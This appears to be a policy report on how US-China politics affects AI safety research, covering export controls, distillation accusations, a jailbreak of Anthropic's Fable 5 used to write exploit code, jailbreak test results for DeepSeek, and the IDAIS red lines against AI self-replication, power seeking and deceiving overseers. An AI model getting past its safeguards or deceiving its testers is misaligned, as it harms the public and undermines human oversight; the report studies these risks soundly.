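A cluster of 750 H100s running continuously provides about 540,000 chip-hours a month. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million hours on similar chips to train V3, its main model of late 2024, so a cluster at the limit would need about five months to do the same. Safety testing takes far less computing power, and a team can usually run an open-weight model on a few eight-chip servers, well under the threshold. The rule would hinder safety research that trains large models repeatedly, for example to find out at which stage of training a model begins to deceive its testers.

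Smaller safety groups could suffer indirectly. If a data centre will not provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Some operators may turn away Chinese customers to avoid the trouble, whatever those customers do with the chips. BIS has exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. It could also exempt safety testing, and it is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

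The Commerce Department said the rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing limits on physical chips. Domestic politics also played a part, as Commerce had come under pressure days earlier over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

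The next day, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and interfering in China's trade with other countries. According to VOA, he also said the rule violated understandings between the two governments and that China would take "necessary measures". Trump was then on his way to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

Early reports suggest that the rule will slow Chinese developers. Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its expected November release, and a source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers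 have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how many licences BIS grants.

A slower schedule could help safety by giving testers longer with each model before a stronger one appears, but it could also harm safety, since a company short of chips has to choose between training its next model and testing its current one. No good evidence yet shows which effect is larger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term. He adds in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that a move to domestic chips could make China's AI industry less vulnerable to restrictions over time. Washington would then have less to offer in a later bargain over safety.

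### Company bans and the distillation dispute

American developers restricted Chinese access to their models before their government asked them to. OpenAI blocked Chinese developers from its API in July 2024. Anthropic already refused to sell access to Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half Chinese-owned, directly or indirectly. It cited "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic argued that Beijing could force such companies to hand over data, and that the companies could use Claude to build competing models.

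The ban on using Claude in China applies to both a drone maker and a university group that studies deception in AI systems, so it blocks the most direct kind of safety research on Claude, which is to question the model and see what it does. Chinese researchers can still read Anthropic's published safety papers.

Chinese developers can also get around restrictions on access to models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, less than 1 per cent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. By September Anthropic was claiming nearly 200 million exchanges, according to The Business Times.

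The US government took up the accusation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that groups based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models (Global News, *White House accuses China of theft of AI technology ahead of summit*, 2026). He promised to share intelligence about them with American companies. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and in September American agencies issued a joint advisory.

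China has denied the accusation and defended the practice, sometimes in the same statement. The Peninsula's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026) reports that Guo called the April memo "entirely baseless". China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest official reply on 27 July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry said that the Americans had no actual evidence and were applying a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also said that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones, which it took as a sign of independent work. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the April memo as the start of a new round of technology controls.

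The argument from timing is weak. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so a short interval does not rule out distillation. The charge of a double standard is stronger. Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method", and objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms of service. But it did not publish the account records behind its accusations, so outsiders cannot check who ran the accounts.

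Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company and government documents. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that, according to these documents, the use of American models' answers has spread from academic experiments into Chinese industry, with Beijing's encouragement. The documents give some independent support to the claim that the practice is common, but they don't prove that a particular company used fraudulent accounts.

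The two sides were closer in private than in their public statements. American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese defended it as a standard technique but were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese made no firm commitment.

Anthropic also opposes distillation on safety grounds, saying that a model trained on Claude's answers is unlikely to inherit Claude's safeguards, so dangerous abilities would spread without protection. This is plausible, because a model trained only on helpful answers does not learn when to refuse. But Anthropic reported no test of a distilled model.

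Measures against distillation hinder safety research everywhere. Anthropic tightened its checks on university accounts and security research programmes because distillers had exploited both. Developers also hide the full reasoning that their models write out before answering, because distillers can train on it. OpenAI has reported an attempt to extract this reasoning, which it linked partly to people associated with Moonshot. Safety researchers want to read the same text for signs that a model is planning to deceive its users, but hiding it from Chinese competitors also hides it from most independent scientists.

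### When Washington barred all foreigners

In June 2026 the US government went much further than any company had. Anthropic had just released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to trusted organisations that defend computer networks. On 12 June Lutnick sent the company an export control letter. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either version, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

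Anthropic published the news the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans.

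The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit. One of the models tested was Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the American government had no power to shut down.

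The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company's account is self-interested, but Anthropic also says that the US centre CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

For 18 days the order kept the model from people who were trying to make it safer. The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff and "cyber defenders from international partners", according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chinese organisations lost little because Anthropic had already barred them, but the many Chinese citizens working in American laboratories did lose access. In a 2022 sample of leading AI researchers at American institutions, the think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent had taken their first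 degree in China, slightly more than in the United States.

### Who can test whose models

Western institutes can test most leading Chinese models without permission. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in 2025 and found that the most secure complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 in the same way, and Hugging Face needed no permission from Z.ai to use GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its computers.

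Chinese testers can do the same with American open-weight models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory included foreign models in its risk tests. But the most capable American models are closed, and their owners decide who may test them.

| Tester | Leading Chinese open-weight models | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Can download them | Early access through voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | Can download them | Tested Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-6 Astra before release, but reportedly not Mythos 5.1 |
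| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Can download them | Began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026, without access to Mythos 5.1 |
| Chinese institutes | Can download them | No authorised access to Claude, and blocked from OpenAI's programming interface |

As the table shows, even America's allies cannot count on access to American models. Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before the model's release on 1 September, although it gave access to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that ENISA had needed months of talks to get the earlier version. If a close ally has to negotiate for each model, a Chinese institute is unlikely to get one under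 present policies.

Open weights let Western testers examine a Chinese model only after its developer has released it, when it is too late to prevent copying. Testers learn nothing about models that Chinese companies keep private. A rival's findings are also easy to dismiss. Lutnick presented CAISI's DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, which gave Chinese readers a reason to see the tests as marketing for American products. Anyone can repeat CAISI's tests because the DeepSeek models are public, but nobody in China can repeat Anthropic's tests of Mythos.

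### The NeurIPS dispute

Scientists can still exchange findings without sharing models, as long as they can publish in the same venues. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the most important, including for research on AI safety. In spring 2026, it briefly seemed that a large part of Chinese industry would have to leave the conference.

On 23 March the American foundation that runs the conference published a handbook for authors. The handbook said that US law required the conference to reject papers from sanctioned institutions, and it linked to a government sanctions database. The database included Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision, according to Caixin Global (2026).

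The China Computer Federation objected within days, on 25 March, and urged researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), CAST also stopped paying for Chinese scholars to attend and said it would no longer count NeurIPS papers when evaluating researchers.

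The organisers backed down the same week. NeurIPS (2026) said the link led to a tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow. It blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, apologised, and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal duties. The new link leads to a list of people and companies under sanctions, according to The Transmitter.

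American law never required NeurIPS to turn away papers by Huawei's researchers. The Treasury Department keeps several sanctions lists, and organisations on the strictest one can do almost no business with Americans. Huawei and the other three companies are on a different list, which only forbids Americans to invest in them. Even for organisations on the strictest list, Treasury guidance from 2004 allows ordinary peer review and copy-editing, and warns only against substantial rewriting or co-authorship.

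The corrected policy leaves nearly all Chinese safety researchers free to take part. The 2026 organising committee includes people from Peking University and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. CAST's penalties may have a longer effect than the original error, because the organisers could correct their handbook in a few days but have no influence over how Chinese universities judge careers. A young researcher who needs credit from CAST has reason to submit elsewhere. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December, and the number of Chinese papers there will be a first indication of how many people followed the boycott.

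### Travel, visas and money

Both governments also make it harder for AI researchers to meet. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that Washington would detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as China believes it did with Huawei's finance chief in 2018. This was advice rather than a formal ban, but those who still travelled had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. Such advice most affects people from the leading companies, who have the first-hand knowledge of frontier models that other safety researchers most need.

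A 2020 US presidential proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers linked to institutions that support China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its army. Its stated aim is to prevent the theft of sensitive technology. The rule can exclude safety researchers because of a university on their CV, whatever they study. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students were welcome. Chinese scientists planning research visits cannot easily tell which statement will apply.

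Funding rules affect projects more than people. Since 2011 Congress has forbidden the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios now heads, to spend money on bilateral work with China without specific authorisation. A 2022 law excludes members of certain foreign talent programmes from federally funded research, because American officials think those programmes encourage scientists to pass on secrets. An American professor can still legally write a paper with a Chinese colleague, but must disclose foreign ties when applying for a federal grant, and an incomplete disclosure can end a career. Many professors may decide that a joint paper isn't worth the risk.

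### How much Americans and Chinese still publish together

The number of joint papers is a rough measure of the effect of these restrictions. Analysts usually count a paper as a US-China collaboration if at least one author lists an American affiliation and at least one lists a Chinese affiliation. On this measure, Stanford's AI Index for 2023 found that joint AI papers had roughly quadrupled since 2010, and that no other pair of countries produced as many. The number rose by only 2.1 per cent from 2020 to 2021.

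More recent figures come from Will Knight of the magazine Wired, who used an AI coding tool to go through the papers at the 2024 and 2025 NeurIPS conferences. He found joint US-China authorship on 134 of 4,497 papers in 2024 and on 141 of 5,290 in 2025. The number rose by about 5 per cent, but the conference grew faster, so the share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent. A drop that small could come from chance or from the tool's mistakes. The figures are consistent with steady cooperation in a growing field, not with a collapse.

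These counts have known weaknesses. They exclude papers that a Chinese citizen at Stanford writes with American colleagues. A paper written by one professor with posts in both countries can count as a collaboration. The counts also omit joint projects that researchers gave up on before writing anything. The 2025 papers predate the NeurIPS dispute.

There seems to be no equally good count of joint papers on AI safety. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 40 per cent of AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022 had American authors and about 12 per cent had Chinese authors, but those shares don't show how often the two groups wrote together. A count of joint papers would also depend on how the analyst defines safety, because a broad definition includes a lot of ordinary work on making image recognition more reliable.

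### Security and safety weighed

Defenders of the restrictions can make a strong argument that access for safety testing also allows distillation. Anthropic lists the signs of a distillation attack as very large volume, highly repetitive prompts and a focus on a few valuable abilities. An automated safety test can look much the same, because a tester measuring whether a model will help with a cyberattack may send it thousands of similar requests and record every answer. A company that gives a Chinese institute enough access for a serious test therefore also gives it enough to copy some of the model's abilities, and cannot tell from the traffic alone which the institute is doing. The Chinese state could also demand the test results. Defenders can add that Chinese scientists have good models of their own to study, since Kimi K3 is close enough to the frontier to show dangerous behaviour.

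That last point is largely right, and it limits the damage. Chinese researchers can use Chinese models instead of Claude to study how to detect deception or stop an agent that ignores a shutdown order. They can publish what they find, and Western laboratories can then apply the methods to their own systems.

The restrictions do the most harm when a government needs to be convinced. American companies say their newest models can do things no earlier model could, and they ask Beijing to take the danger seriously while barring every Chinese institution from checking these claims. Chinese officials who think the warnings are a sales pitch have no way to find out that they are wrong. Neither a chip shortage in China nor an easing of the chip controls would solve this problem.

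The June order is the clearest case of a restriction that hindered safety work and, if Anthropic's tests were accurate, added little security. The chip rule is easier to defend because most safety tests fall far below its threshold. The bans on Chinese customers have no such threshold, so they block a researcher who wants to ask Claude a hundred questions about shutdown as well as a company that wants to ask it 13 million questions.

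## Agreements between scientists: the International Dialogues and the Singapore Consensus

Since 2023, Andrew Yao and other Chinese scientists have signed five joint statements with foreign colleagues on the dangers of advanced AI. Yao won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and runs an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A Chinese official who thinks Anthropic's warnings are a sales pitch might still listen to him. The signatories have asked for more than either government has accepted, including limits on what AI systems may do.

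### Who meets, who pays and who signs

Yao convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. They met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, on 18–20 October, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). They published their statement on 31 October, the day before Britain opened its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

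The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, organises the meetings. It began in 2023 as a project of the research group FAR.AI and later became independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Open Philanthropy, an American funder that works on risks from advanced AI, recommended grants of $1,167,513 for the forum's policy work. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $450,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026. The forum says it takes no money from companies that develop AI.

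IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signatories at Ditchley, four of them from institutions in mainland China. The 2025 Shanghai meeting had 32, nearly half of them Chinese. Fewer signatories have been American than the phrase "US-China dialogue" might suggest, since Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton both work in Canada. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. The head of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing.

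Critics object that the Chinese signatories are not independent of the state, and some plainly aren't. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed three of the statements. Two staff members of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, signed in Shanghai. They probably could not have signed anything the Party firmly opposed, so their signatures are better evidence of what Beijing tolerates than of what they privately believe.

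But people close to the state can also reach officials. After the Beijing meeting in 2024, the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Enthusiasm expressed in private does not commit officials to anything, but scientists without connections would not have been able to meet them.

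The organisers choose whom to invite and want to reduce extreme risks from AI, so the guests from both China and the West are probably more worried about those risks than the average AI researcher. Their statements show that worried scientists from both sides can agree, but not how widely other researchers share their views.

### The Beijing red lines

At Ditchley, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that everyone benefits from it, whoever pays. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they also wanted governments to define red lines that would trigger the shutdown of any AI system that crossed them. They left most of these red lines to be defined later.

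They drew five in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives them in this order:

1. **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. Creating a new system that is at least as capable counts too.
2. **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
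3. **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
5. **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

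To enforce the lines, the scientists proposed that governments register models and training runs above a certain size or capability. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets.

Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are open to interpretation. A strict reader could say that OpenAI's agents crossed the fourth line when they attacked Hugging Face, because they showed the ability. A lenient reader could say that they did not, because no serious loss occurred.

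The first line has a bigger gap, because it allows an AI system to build its successor as long as people approve and help. American companies describe their present work this way. The recursive self-improvement that Dario Amodei fears could therefore advance far without crossing the line.

### What Venice would require of governments

The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with institutions. Gardels's essay *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reprints the dialogue's three proposals in full.

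| Proposal | What a government would have to do |
|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness agreements and institutions | Join an international body of national AI safety authorities; adopt minimum measures, including registration of models and "tripwires" that signal danger; plan for incidents and report them |
| Safety assurance framework | Require regular tests for dangerous capabilities; give independent auditors access to developers' staff, systems and records; monitor models after release; recognise other countries' equivalent rules |
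| Independent research on safety and verification | Help pay for global research funds, which would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development; support methods by which states could check each other's claims |

The second proposal also includes early-warning thresholds, set below the red lines. Once a model crossed one, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the chance of harm is low. Engineers in other dangerous industries already write such cases. A government could forbid further training or release until independent experts had approved the case.

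China's filing system provides some of the mechanisms this would require, while the United States would need new legislation. Both countries would have to give auditors new legal rights, and neither would easily accept a foreign body judging its rules.

Members of the Venice group wanted governments to be able to discuss risks without making companies reveal proprietary information to competitors, according to a New York Times report reposted by Portside.

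### Shanghai, London and a statement in two languages

In July 2025 the scientists met in Shanghai to discuss AI deception. They said some systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. At Ditchley they had raised this as a future concern. They repeated their call for mandatory testing and for red lines that an international body could verify, and added one for systems that are safe by design.

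The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, co-hosted by Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories predicted that within a year people with minimal resources would have some of the cyberattack abilities that only states used to have, and that biological misuse would follow. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate prevention.

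The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted a "legal compact" behind these thresholds, not just voluntary promises. The Chinese signatories accepted that delay is particularly important for open-weight models, a real concession because many Chinese companies release their best models this way.

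Earlier statements were largely about machines escaping human control, while the London statement concentrates on terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. Washington and Beijing can both oppose such people without accusing each other of anything. But the recommendations say very little about attacks by states, which each government fears from the other.

Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the official Chinese translation alongside the English original, so readers can test the objection that shared wording hides different meanings. The two versions differ in three notable ways.

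- The English footnote defines "non-state actors" as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that are willing and able to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation.
- The English text puts trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake. The Chinese text has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.
- The English text asks states to commit to prevention efforts, whereas the Chinese text asks them to commit to working *together* on prevention.

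The sums look like a translation mistake or a leftover from an earlier draft. If officials copied the English and Chinese footnotes into an agreement, they would immediately disagree about its scope. A private hacking firm that works for an intelligence service fits the English definition because it is non-governmental, but falls outside the Chinese one because it has its government's authorisation. Western governments have accused China of using such contractors.

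### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 more than 100 experts from eleven countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical research, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. They published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) on 8 May. It sorts research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is, including tests for dangerous capabilities and loss of control.
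- **Development** covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and check the result.
- **Control** covers how to monitor a finished system and intervene when it misbehaves.

A second meeting in May 2026 produced an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because misuse and accidents had grown despite efforts to prevent them.

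The 2026 edition began as a draft combining proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. The draft went to a steering committee and everyone at the conference, and was then revised over several rounds of written and spoken comments. Five of the committee's 14 members come from Chinese organisations and four from American ones.

The 2026 list of contributors is longer than any IDAIS list and covers a much broader range of companies. The Chinese contributors include Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Tsinghua. The American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Harvard and Berkeley. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and xAI are not on the list. Neither is CAISI, the American government's testing centre, although the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes all sent people.

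The participants could agree on so much partly because they left policy out. They ranked research problems without having to say whether a company should stop training a model or whether China should be able to buy chips. Casper and Mindermann say that rivals can share some safety work while giving up little, as Boeing and Airbus do with information on aviation safety. They add that contributors speak for themselves and not for their organisations.

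The Singapore Consensus also includes a glossary, which partly addresses hidden differences in meaning. It defines "control" as monitoring a system and intervening where necessary. Chinese officials use a similar word more broadly. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) lists "controllability" among its aims, and in Chinese technology policy a "controllable" product is often one that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. Researchers can use the glossary to check whether they are studying the same problem, though it can't stop officials from using the word in that other sense.

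### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit, including China and the United States, agreed to support an independent report on the state of the science. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023).

For the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed to the report and had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The AI report's writers can publish findings that a government dislikes, but a government that nominates a panel member does not thereby endorse any particular finding.

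China backed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report and the United States declined to, according to the Substack newsletter *Disappointed But Not Surprised*. Researchers at American institutions took part anyway. Singer and Munga (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the edition the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. If the newsletter is right, Washington stayed out of this edition, whereas the usual complaint about such exercises is that Beijing does.

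Bengio's report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic effects on society, according to a summary by the think tank IISD. China's framework 3.0 has three roughly similar categories, but its clause on export controls does not obviously fit any of those in Bengio's report.

### Private talks between Americans and Chinese

Smaller Track 2 talks include only Americans and Chinese, and they produce much less in writing. The best-known series, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua, began in 2019 and deals with military uses of AI. Fu Ying and John Allen, then president of Brookings, described some of the discussions in a joint essay in 2020. Scott Singer of Carnegie also convenes Track 2 talks. Tsinghua has reported a visit by the Safe AI Forum in March 2026, but its account mentions only "academic exchanges and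 discussions" on key safety issues.

Participants usually speak more freely when nobody will quote them, but this secrecy makes it almost impossible for outsiders to judge what the talks achieve. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings group had worked on closely related questions and may have contributed to the agreement, but officials in both countries had their own reasons to agree.

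### What reached official documents

The 2025 governance report from the ITU, a UN agency, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements, so its writers knew of them. Elsewhere the evidence is mostly resemblance and timing.

| What scientists proposed or described | What appeared later | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines on self-replication and power seeking (Beijing, March 2024) | China's framework 1.0 warns of AI that copies itself and seeks power (September 2024) | Suggestive, but safety researchers had discussed both for years |
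| Early-warning thresholds below red lines (Venice, September 2024) | "Yellow lines" and "red lines" from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory (July 2025) | Good, since two of the laboratory's researchers signed in Venice |
| AI that deceives its creators (Shanghai, July 2025) | Framework 3.0 describes models that hide their behaviour in tests (September 2026) | Weak, since its drafters cite industry reports |
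| Limited permissions and traceable identities for AI agents (Singapore, July 2026) | Similar rules in an appendix to framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Suggestive, but these are ordinary security precautions |
| A third of AI research spending for safety (2023 and 2024) | No known adoption by either government | None |

The laboratory's yellow and red lines, the best-supported case, are not government policy. Chinese officials have also expressed a view close to the Ditchley idea of a shutdown. One statement in MIRI's collection says humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", but doesn't define those moments.

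The scientists called AI safety a "public good." In April 2025, Xi told a Politburo study session that AI itself could be an international public good that benefits humanity. A government that accepts the scientists' version should share safety research, while one that accepts Xi's should share the technology itself, which is an argument against export controls.

Neither country has adopted the proposals that would demand the most from governments. Neither lets independent experts block a training run or makes access to its market depend on an international audit. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 includes outside auditors, but no public evidence connects it to the Venice dialogue.

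The scientists don't claim to represent their governments. Gardels answers this objection by pointing to the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. He credits them with influencing several treaties, including the partial ban on nuclear tests. But Pugwash had participants who could take ideas into government. Jerome Wiesner attended its Moscow meeting in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser weeks later. CAICT's staff and Fu Ying give the AI dialogues similar connections in Beijing, but no signatory has obvious ones in the Trump administration.

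## International bodies with and without China

Putting scientists' proposed tests and red lines into practice requires bodies run by governments. So far, the United States and China have participated together mainly in the largest and least demanding of these. China is not a member of the network of government institutes that test models together, and the United States has not joined the organisation that China set up in Shanghai. American and Chinese experts both serve on a UN scientific panel, although the United States voted against appointing it.

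### Four summits

Britain hosted the first in a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Each ended with a non-binding declaration that governments could choose to sign.

| Summit | United States | China | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | The text warned of possible catastrophic harm from frontier models but gave nobody any duties |
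| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed the leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement | Attended the ministers' session but signed neither text | Beijing seems to have given no detailed public reason |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Vice President Vance attacked excessive regulation; the text's stress on inclusion and wide access suited China |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | The text contained no concrete commitments |

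The division over testing goes back to the Bletchley summit. On the second day, Britain gathered a smaller group of governments and companies that did not include China. The group agreed to test new models before release, and most of its governments later formed the network of AI safety institutes.

In Seoul, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) promised more than its government did. It joined 15 other developers in pledging not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds they had set themselves. The pledge may have had little effect, since Zhipu, Meta and xAI all signed it and each got a D in the Future of Life Institute's safety index 19 months later.

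At the Paris summit, Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi Jinping's special envoy, but his delegation kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the summit failed to produce concrete safety protocols like those from Bletchley and Seoul. The text that Washington refused to sign therefore asked for less on safety than the ones it had already signed.

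The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. A text that so many governments can sign within days probably commits them to very little. The two countries' signatures are better evidence of who held office and what the host wanted to discuss than of readiness to work together.

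### Ten institutes without China

The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The United States chaired its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called China "notable by its absence" because China had attended the Bletchley summit.

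The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists four tasks: research, joint testing, shared ways of interpreting tests, and bringing in countries at all levels of development. At the launch, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for outside research on AI-generated fakes, according to a fact sheet from NIST (2024), the standards agency that houses CAISI. The money was not for a common budget or for testing frontier models. The American share of $3.8 million was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration closed in 2025.

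The network has published three joint tests.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Language test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |
| Models tested | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models, at least three with open weights |
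| Material | School mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, covering crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks | About 1,500 fraud and leak tasks in nine languages, and two public sets of hacking tasks |
| Main lesson | Small differences in method change the score | Safeguards are slightly weaker outside English | Agents are much harder to test than chatbots, and probably less safe |

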